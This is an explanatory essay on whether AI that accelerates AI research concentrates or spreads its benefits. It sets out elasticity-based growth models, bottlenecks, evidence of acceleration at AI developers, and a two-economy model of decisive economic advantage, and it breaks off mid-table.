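# Whether AI That Builds Better AI Concentrates or Spreads Its Benefits

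## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to develop more capable AI. It can be partial, as when a model writes some of the code that trains its successor, or complete, with AI doing all of the work. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI into AI progress, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for development that runs without people. In the broad sense, it is already happening. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI writes most of the code at the major AI companies. It is still unclear who will end up with the benefits.

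Some expect leads to compound. The leader, meaning the developer, firm or country with the most capable AI, has the best tools for AI research, so it improves fastest, gets even better tools, and moves further ahead of its followers. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this reasoning, together with the military conclusions that often go with it, the "dominance doctrine". In the doctrine as they describe it, once AI does most of the research, any gap in capability can only grow. An Anthropic pitch deck quoted in the paper predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Amodei is more careful in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, where he says there is "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead becomes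 a durable one.

Others expect rivals to erode the lead, as they did with earlier technologies. Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) describes this position before arguing against it. In this view, AI will grow the way industry grew in the Industrial Revolution, across many projects that trade with and steal from one another, and coalitions will form against any front-runner. People who think this way can grant that AI will transform the economy. Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study for the research organization RAND, describes them as unsure how fast the technology will spread but fairly sure that followers eventually converge on the leader. Sytsma's shorter essay of the same name gives two precedents, Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, both of which eroded.

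Some reasons are also specific to AI. An article in Lawfare calls AI knowledge leaky because rivals rapidly copy and distill it (distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* adds espionage as another reason, and quotes Amodei conceding that a state whose top priority was to steal Anthropic's models would succeed. Extra spending may also bring smaller and smaller gains. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) summarizes research which found that diminishing returns to compute, the computing power used for AI, eventually shrink the gap between high-budget and low-budget models.

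### What can concentrate, and among whom

Concentration means that a few actors hold a rising share of some good, so a claim about it is incomplete unless it names the good and the actors. Four goods matter most in this dispute: capability (what an actor's AI systems can do), revenue from selling AI, income across the economy, and control. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favors, even when others resist, and that definition is adequate for control.

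The actors being compared also vary. Developers compete with each other, and so do countries. Among firms that only use AI, early adopters may outgrow late ones. Within a country, income may move from workers to the owners of capital. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours expects this to happen by default as AI automates more work. The same page gives a rough baseline for today's distribution, in which no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 percent.

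One benefit can concentrate while another spreads. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that makes its AI available to nearly everyone, which spreads use of the technology, but still captures almost all of the economic benefit because of how the market works.

Conversely, a handful of sellers can hold most of the revenue in a market where users hold most of the value, and there is some evidence that this is happening with AI chatbots. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that asked people how much money they would want in return for giving up chatbots. The answers implied that consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, is substantially larger than the revenue of the companies selling the chatbots.

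Capability can also spread among developers while ownership of hardware stays concentrated. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek, working under US export controls, released R1, a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. R1 narrowed the gap in capability between developers but did little to change who owns the hardware. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

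An economy's share of total income is also different from its level of income. Suppose two economies each produce 100 units, and AI raises one to 400 and the other to 200. The leader's share rises from a half to two-thirds, so income is more concentrated, but the follower is twice as rich as before. This is very different from the follower getting poorer, though whether it is a bad outcome depends on what the extra share lets the leader do and on how much one cares about relative position.

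Diffusion is the spread of a technology, or of the gains from it, to actors who did not develop it. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, the technology spreads to every organization with the hardware to run it. The gains go to those who put it to work, which requires chips, electricity, staff and customers. For this reason, Sytsma separates capability from deployment, the extent to which an economy turns AI into productive labor. Two countries with equally good models may deploy them on very different scales.

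### The argument for concentration

The argument has four premises:

1. Better AI speeds up AI progress strongly enough to matter.
2. The leader gains more speed than followers can recover by catching up.
3. A lead in capability becomes a lead in income.
4. Institutions do not prevent this.

"Strongly enough" calls for a number, and economists usually supply one in the form of an elasticity: the percentage change in one quantity that a one percent change in another causes, with everything else held fixed. For an output $Y$ and an input $X$,

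$$\varepsilon_{Y,X} = \frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log X} = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial X}\cdot\frac{X}{Y}.$$

If one percent more capability raises the pace of AI research by 0.3 percent, the elasticity is 0.3. If it stays at 0.3 over a large range, doubling capability multiplies the pace by $2^{0.3}$, or about 1.23. Elasticities along a chain multiply. Suppose one percent better algorithms raise capability by 0.5 percent, and one percent more capability raises the rate of new discoveries by 0.4 percent. Then one percent better algorithms raise the rate of discovery by 0.2 percent through that route. Cunningham and colleagues use products of this kind to measure feedback in AI research. They roughly estimate that the feedback is, for now, too weak to keep progress accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as researchers and compute. Benefits could still concentrate if that estimate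 is right, because even a weaker boost matters if the leader gets it and the followers do not.

The two camps disagree most directly about catching up. In an exchange prompted by the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one side held that preventing the spread of technology would take "a large and coordinated effort". The other replied that people leak, spy and imitate at human speed, so if AI lets a country make progress at 100 times the normal rate, its ideas will not reach other countries 100 times faster. The reply seems right for knowledge people carry in their heads. It is less convincing for distillation, because a follower can start collecting a model's outputs on the day the leader begins to sell access, and can use its own AI to do the work.

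A lead in capability also doesn't automatically bring profit. Competition between several developers with similar products may lower prices until customers receive most of the benefit, and the chatbot experiments suggest that customers already receive much of it. A leader might also have to keep its best system off the market for security reasons and earn nothing from it directly.

Institutions include competition law, taxes, export controls, courts, elections, and the arrangements that decide who may use which AI system. 80,000 Hours says existing laws might keep power in check, but worries that today's checks and balances suit a world that runs on human labor. Some institutions already slow the leaders down. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Other institutions restrict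 access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Government intervention may therefore concentrate capability further, whatever its purpose.

The argument requires all four premises to be true. If AI speeds up research but followers speed up as much as the leader and copy its other advances, everyone progresses faster and nobody pulls ahead. If the leader pulls ahead but customers get the value because of competition, capability becomes concentrated but income may not. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, would give all four together about a 41 percent chance.

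The chance that income concentrates could still be higher than that, because AI speeding up AI research is not the only possible cause. Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion, runaway progress driven by AI improving AI, "sufficient but not necessary" for lasting economic dominance. Even if the premise about AI research is false, two other feedback loops could concentrate income. In a deployment–learning loop, wider use of AI can yield data and experience that improve it, which widens its use again. In a reinvestment loop, income from AI can pay for hardware that brings in more income.

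### Time lag and capability ratio

How far behind a follower is depends on the measure. The time lag is how long the follower takes to reach a capability the leader already has. The capability ratio is the leader's capability divided by the follower's at the same moment. If capability doubles every $D$ months and the follower is $L$ months behind, the ratio is

$$R = 2^{L/D}.$$

If a follower is six months behind the leader and capability doubles once a year, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is $2^{6/12}$, or about 1.41. If capability doubles every three months, the same six-month lag gives a ratio of $2^{6/3}$, which is 4. To keep the ratio at 1.41 in the faster case, the follower would have to cut its lag to about six weeks.

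If capability doubles at a steady rate, a fixed lag between leader and follower gives a fixed ratio between their capabilities. The ratio grows when progress accelerates, and there are signs that progress has accelerated. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete on their own used to double about every seven months and has more recently doubled about every four. By that measure, a constant six-month lag would have meant a ratio of 1.8 before and 2.8 now. Acceleration is therefore a problem for followers even if they copy well. Cunningham and colleagues warn that fairly small gaps in technical skill between developers could lead to large gaps in effective capability.

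*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws a central step in Kokotajlo's 2019 argument that one project could keep its lead through a period of rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. (DSA is a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of an edge to take over the world.) The correction uses a small model in which each project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the ideas it can already use. If every project hoards its discoveries, the leader's surplus of ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same, just as the distance between two identical cars grows when they accelerate up a ramp three seconds apart. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, its surplus still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically because its rivals can use those public ideas too. A leader that makes only a small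 part of the field's progress therefore finds a three-year lead very hard to keep once the field speeds up. Kokotajlo still maintained that a shorter lead may be enough to dominate when technology moves faster.

Which measure matters depends on the use. A hospital waiting for software that reads scans as well as a specialist cares about the lag, because a six-month wait is just as long however much the leader improves in that time. The ratio matters to a bank if its attackers have the leader's newest model while its own defenses run on a follower's.

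Capability has no natural unit, so a fourfold lead on some index does not mean four times the income. If the elasticity of income with respect to capability were 0.5, a fourfold lead would double income. If it were 0.1, the same lead would raise income by about 15 percent.

### How far developers use AI in their own research

The most detailed account comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines and ignores quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without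 AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported their own gains as 1.4 to 2 times. They also quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

People still supply most of the judgment about what to work on. Anthropic had its models suggest alternatives at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path. Another model, given the outcome of each session, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

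These numbers all measure how much AI helps the people who have it, and none is a comparison of a leader with a follower. A follower that rents the leader's public models gets much of the same help. The leader's private advantage comes from its unreleased models, and 80,000 Hours notes that companies already use some such models internally.

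## When AI that improves AI speeds up its own progress

The argument for concentration assumes that better AI speeds up AI progress enough to matter. In a mild case, AI makes research faster by a fixed multiple, and the pace then settles. In the extreme case, the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. The mathematician I. J. Good took the extreme case for granted, writing in 1965 that a machine smarter than people could design still better machines and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues use a sequence of growth models to show why it might not.

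### Diminishing returns and the feedback that offsets them

The sequence begins with a model of invention that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the AI version, researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, $A$, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. A method that reaches the same capability with half the compute doubles $A$. By one measure, based on the training needed to match OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

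A research staff of size $L$ adds to $A$ at the rate

$$\dot A = L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers add to progress, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate, $L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is above zero, a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower proportional progress. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth took ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms have found it too, leaving aside any help from AI.

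The next model adds AI to the research staff. Capability, $C$, depends on algorithmic efficiency and on training compute, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. Efficiency now affects the rate of discovery directly and also through capability. Elasticities multiply along each route, and the routes add up:

$$\mathcal{E} = \varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}.$$

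If this total elasticity is above one, efficiency grows faster as it rises, so the acceleration sustains itself. At exactly one, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate. Below one, growth slows unless someone adds more researchers or compute.

Suppose one percent more efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.4 percent. It also raises capability by one percent, which raises the rate of discovery by another 0.5 percent. The total effect is 0.9, which is below 1, so progress slows down. If one percent more capability raised the rate of discovery by 0.7 percent instead, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up by itself.

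Full automation of research does not guarantee a total above one. The total depends only on how much each improvement adds to the next, not on how many people remain on the staff. That amount can shrink even in a fully automated laboratory as easy discoveries run out.

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could still produce a very large burst of progress. If the total elasticity is 0.5 and automation makes research ten times faster overnight, the growth rate jumps tenfold and then declines, returning to its old level once efficiency has risen a hundredfold. If efficiency was tripling every year before the jump, that hundredfold gain takes about 20 months, compared with more than four years at the old pace. For someone worried about a leader pulling away, this burst might matter more than whether the acceleration lasts.

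### Putting numbers to the condition

To estimate the feedback, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes from results on many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 158.6 in March 2026. At that pace, a one-point gain takes a little less than a month.

They also combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity, research effort, $R$. The condition then becomes

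$$\underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot A,R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}}_{\text{return to research}}\cdot\;\varepsilon_{R,C}\;\cdot\;\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

When progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. The elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is about 6.5. This estimate is based on historical data in which doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to index scores, assuming that better algorithms are equivalent to more compute.

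The remaining term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the extra research effort that one more index point brings. It has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure by assuming that AI gave researchers no measurable boost in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's research staff have since reported a fourfold gain. That is $\ln(4)/16$, or about 9 percent per point. Meeting the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

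Several of the inputs behind this apparently comfortable margin are guesses. The fourfold gain is self-reported and concerns a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2026) had already judged an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence, citing the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold a year, depending partly on whether they cover only the initial training on text or also everything done afterwards. Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

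| Assumption | Threshold per index point | Estimated gain per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% |
| AI doubled productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labor, which is half of research effort | 15% | 4% |

With the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress, the feedback is already strong enough, which reverses the conclusion. The other changes in the table make the feedback look weaker. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could therefore understate the gain from the latest one.

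Another way to estimate $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, without surveys, is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a measure of how far a smarter model can replace a larger number of models. Work from 2023 puts that measure between 0.15 and 0.3 on the scale of Epoch's index. Suppose a developer has replaced all its human researchers and splits its spending evenly between AI labor and experiments. Each index point then adds between 7.5 and 15 percent to research effort, which is at best just below the threshold, even with research fully automated. However, the 2023 work is out of date, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what developers spend on AI labor.

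Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as they used to. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that AI coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

### Income that buys more compute

The calibration holds compute fixed, but developers that earn more can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this reinvestment loop by letting capability raise output, $Y$, which pays for training compute $T$, data $D$, experimental compute $E$ and the compute $K$ that runs AI researchers. Let $s = \varepsilon_{C,A}/(1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A})$, which measures how much capability eventually gains from faster discovery once diminishing returns are counted. Acceleration now sustains itself when

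$$s\,\varepsilon_{\dot A,C} \;+\; (\varepsilon_{C,D}+\varepsilon_{C,T})\,\varepsilon_{Y,C} \;+\; s\,(\varepsilon_{\dot A,K}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,E})\,\varepsilon_{Y,C} \;>\; 1.$$

The first term comes from better algorithms, the second from more training compute and data, and the third from more compute for research.

With a gain of 9 percent per index point, better algorithms contribute about 0.56, so income would have to contribute the other 0.44 to bring the total to 1. If income contributed only by funding training compute, each index point would have to raise output by about 7 percent.

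For the whole economy, that is far from happening. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. It is more plausible if $Y$ is the revenue of one AI developer. Revenue at these companies has roughly tripled each year, which at the recent pace of progress is about 7 percent per index point. Some of that growth would have happened without new models, as customers found more uses for the old ones, so the effect of capability is smaller. Developers also get most of the money they spend from investors, who may pay for capability before it arrives.

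Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* to an economy with several sectors, where research in each sector raises the productivity of research in the others. Growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they explain that this requires a dollar spent on running AI to eventually return more than a dollar of output. Whether it does depends on the labor share today, how fast ideas get harder to find in each technology sector, and how many tasks AI has taken over.

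If AI took over 13 percent of tasks in every sector, that would be enough for explosive growth, and 8 percent would double the ordinary growth rate. Automating a task in computer hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.

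In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the equations goes to infinity. Real output can't do that, so the result is best read as growth becoming too fast for the model to describe. The simulation assumes full automation of software research and doesn't forecast when it will happen, so it is compatible with the finding that today's feedback is too weak.

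The low thresholds depend on Davidson and colleagues' assumption that plentiful output from automated tasks can keep making up for scarce output from human ones. If the human tasks instead hold everything else back, extra AI workers add less and less, and growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Even then, explosive growth could take decades to become visible in an economy only just past the threshold.

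Forethought, the research organization where Tom Davidson works, judges that once AI has automated the relevant research, there is about a 50 percent chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration alone. It puts the chance at 65 percent for a loop in which AI designs better chips and 80 percent for one in which AI helps produce more chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a 60 percent chance of a software explosion compressing more than three years of progress at the recent pace into one year.

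### Where the loop can stall

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a general account of bottlenecks. Research consists of many tasks, AI can do some of them, and weak output on one task holds back the whole. With a fixed research budget, a small percentage improvement in AI speeds up research by that percentage times the share of the budget spent on machines. This share shrinks as AI improves, because the tasks AI does become cheap and the money moves to the other tasks.

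Suppose AI can do half the tasks in research and becomes infinitely good at them. If research can go only as fast as its slowest task, its pace is twice what it was when AI merely matched people on cost. With a somewhat milder bottleneck ($\theta = -1$ in Jones's notation), the pace is four times as fast. In both cases, it then stops rising until AI can do more of the tasks.

Experiments are the most discussed possible bottleneck. An AI researcher with a thousand ideas still needs compute to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for work other than final training runs. Attempts to measure how well extra researchers can replace experimental compute have been inconclusive.

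Algorithmic progress may also depend on ever larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If discoveries help mainly in larger runs, progress slows when the runs stop growing, however many AI researchers there are. One counterargument is that researchers looked for methods suited to large runs because compute was growing. An AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware might look for different methods, as academic groups with little compute already do. That's plausible, but nobody has tested it at a leading developer.

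Data could run short too. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* summarizes a small-scale study that found data accounted for most of the improvement in open training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Developers can probably benefit only once from better filtering of existing text. The exercises and feedback used in later training are easier to produce in quantity, and AI can help make them, so this shortage may ease as models improve.

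Human judgment is harder to assess because the results depend heavily on the task. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. METR (2026) cautions that such benchmarks often resemble textbook problems, and that success on them may not carry over to algorithms that experts have already heavily optimized.

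Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

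Agents have done less well where people had already worked extensively on the problem. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress had nearly stopped after they spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each further 1 percent improvement and kept finding improvements for longer.

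Anthropic has hit a bottleneck because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can go. If people keep 5 percent of the work and AI does the rest instantly, the work goes at most 20 times faster. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from patient trial and error, which AI does well, and that models may also acquire good research judgment. The first point supports a large speedup, but the speedup can keep growing only if the human share of the work keeps shrinking, which depends on models acquiring that judgment.

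### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI's progress could accelerate in some kinds of work and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's effect on hospitals, schools and building sites barely changed.

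Some expect progress to speed up first in fields where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as programming and mathematics. An earlier speedup also looked uneven. Three of Epoch AI's four measures of capability accelerated around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on such conditions.

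Narrow progress can also run out. If training has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that step free only halves the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that stops once the unimproved step accounts for most of the cost. Similarly, a component that already runs at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

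Narrow acceleration would favor AI developers, along with programmers, mathematicians and others whose work is easy to check. Patients would wait longer to benefit, because clinical trials can't run faster than the disease progresses. Narrow acceleration would also weaken the reinvestment loop, since a developer whose models improve mostly at designing models has less to sell to everyone else.

Narrow progress could still bring power. In the first weeks of an Anthropic security project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in important systems. Whoever first makes a large advance in that skill has something valuable, even if broad capabilities have barely improved. Narrow progress can also lead to broader capabilities, for example if AI researchers discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

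### Evidence from late 2026

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

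METR's assessment bears directly on the compute bottleneck. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. Outsiders must take that guess largely on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

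If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on compute as well as algorithms, so for progress to double, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, labor must have sped up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy discoveries sooner, which raises the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold.

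If labor and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a tenfold speedup in labor raises total research effort only about threefold. That is less than the nearly twelvefold increase over 16 index points that the calibration requires for self-sustaining acceleration. Cotra nevertheless thinks the speedup could compound extremely rapidly.

The doubling may have another explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speedup in 2024, when OpenAI introduced large-scale training in reasoning. Anthropic's models showed no speedup then but sped up in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic adopted the same technique later. In that case, each company has sped up once, and the frontier as a whole hasn't accelerated twice. METR acknowledges that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but it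 attributes most of the remaining speedup to AI. The public data can't show which explanation is right.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the assessment as evidence that better models produce more research labor than he had thought. He changed his mind less about compute. If extra labor were nearly useless without faster growth in compute, Anthropic could not have doubled its pace. But a limit that takes effect only at several times today's pace would not have shown up yet. He concludes that it "could still go either way".

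OpenAI's data show a sharper break. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. The text was OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 14 percent a year after it.

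AI feedback is one possible cause of the steep curve. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary one, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once, with a backlog of unused compute to draw on. If so, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas AI feedback should keep it steep or make it steeper. A few more models should help show which explanation is right.

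Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks and learn from the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. The capability indexes also don't show a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain this gap, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they turn longer answers into better ones, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

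## When a head start grows and when it shrinks

Faster AI progress does not by itself separate a leader from its followers. If AI doubled the pace of research at every developer on the same day, the order of the field would stay the same, and a follower six months behind would need only three months to cover the distance.The leader's better research tools can still open a gap. Take two developers with the same staff and hardware who share nothing. The follower travels the leader's path some months later, so, as with any fixed lag, the ratio between them widens while progress is accelerating. It narrows while progress is slowing down. Copying then works against the gap. In the terms of the acceleration condition, a small gap in algorithmic efficiency, measured in logarithms, grows at the yearly rate

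$$(\mathcal{E}-1)\,g-d,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the total elasticity of discovery with respect to efficiency, $g$ is the growth rate of efficiency, and $d$ is the rate at which copying closes the gap.

Suppose efficiency triples every year, so $g$ is about 1.1, and $d$ is 0.14. If $\mathcal{E}$ is 1.1, progress keeps accelerating by itself, but the gap slowly closes because 0.11 is less than 0.14. If $\mathcal{E}$ is 1.3, the gap widens at about 0.19 a year. If feedback is below the self-sustaining level, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it is today, two equally equipped developers would converge even without copying. This calculation leaves out the extra hardware that real leaders often have.

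Sharing improvements can make progress accelerate. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models several developers whose improvements lead to further improvements, both in their own laboratories and elsewhere. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each improvement at one leads to 0.6 further improvements of the same size there and 0.5 at the other. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more in total, so the two laboratories together can sustain acceleration that neither could sustain alone. In Burtsev's simulations, the gap between closed laboratories with different amounts of internal feedback gradually widens. An open group, in which no member could accelerate alone, gets from general AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the closed laboratories. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanisms, so the durations are not forecasts.

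### A model of two economies

In a RAND study, Sytsma applies the question to whole economies, asking when a lead in AI becomes a decisive economic advantage. This means that the lead reinforces itself and widens the income gap until the follower can no longer realistically restore the balance. The term refers only to resources. A country with such an advantage may be unable or unwilling to dominate others politically or militarily.

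The model has a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a bloc. AI can replace people in every task, so the workforce is the sum of human and AI labor. Output per person is

$$Y_i = k_i^{\alpha}\,\bigl[X_i(1+\eta a_i)\bigr]^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $k_i$ is capital per person, $X_i$ is the quality of technology, $a_i$ is the number of AI agents per human worker, and $\eta$ is an agent's productivity relative to a person's. Capital's share of income, $\alpha$, is 0.3. Sytsma lets $\eta$ range from 1 to 16, reasoning that an AI can work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 and might also be up to four times as efficient.

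The rest of the model follows the gaps between the two economies. Let $x$ be the logarithm of the leader's technology divided by the follower's. Let $z$ be the same for deployment, measured by $1+\eta a$, and $h$ the same for hardware capacity. A gap of 0.69 is then a twofold lead, and doubling a gap squares the ratio. After an initial head start, the gaps change each year according to

$$\dot x = \phi + \lambda_x x + \beta\min(z,h),$$

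$$\dot z = \xi + \rho x + \lambda_z z - \tau\max(z-h,\,0),$$

$$\dot h = \psi + \mu y + \lambda_h h,$$

where $y$ is the gap in income. The symbols $\lambda$ and $\beta$ have different meanings here than in the model of invention.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi$, $\xi$, $\psi$ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
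| $\lambda_x$ | How fast the technology gap closes by itself (if negative) or feeds on itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| $\lambda_z$ | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| $\lambda_h$ | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| $\beta$ | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| $\rho$ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
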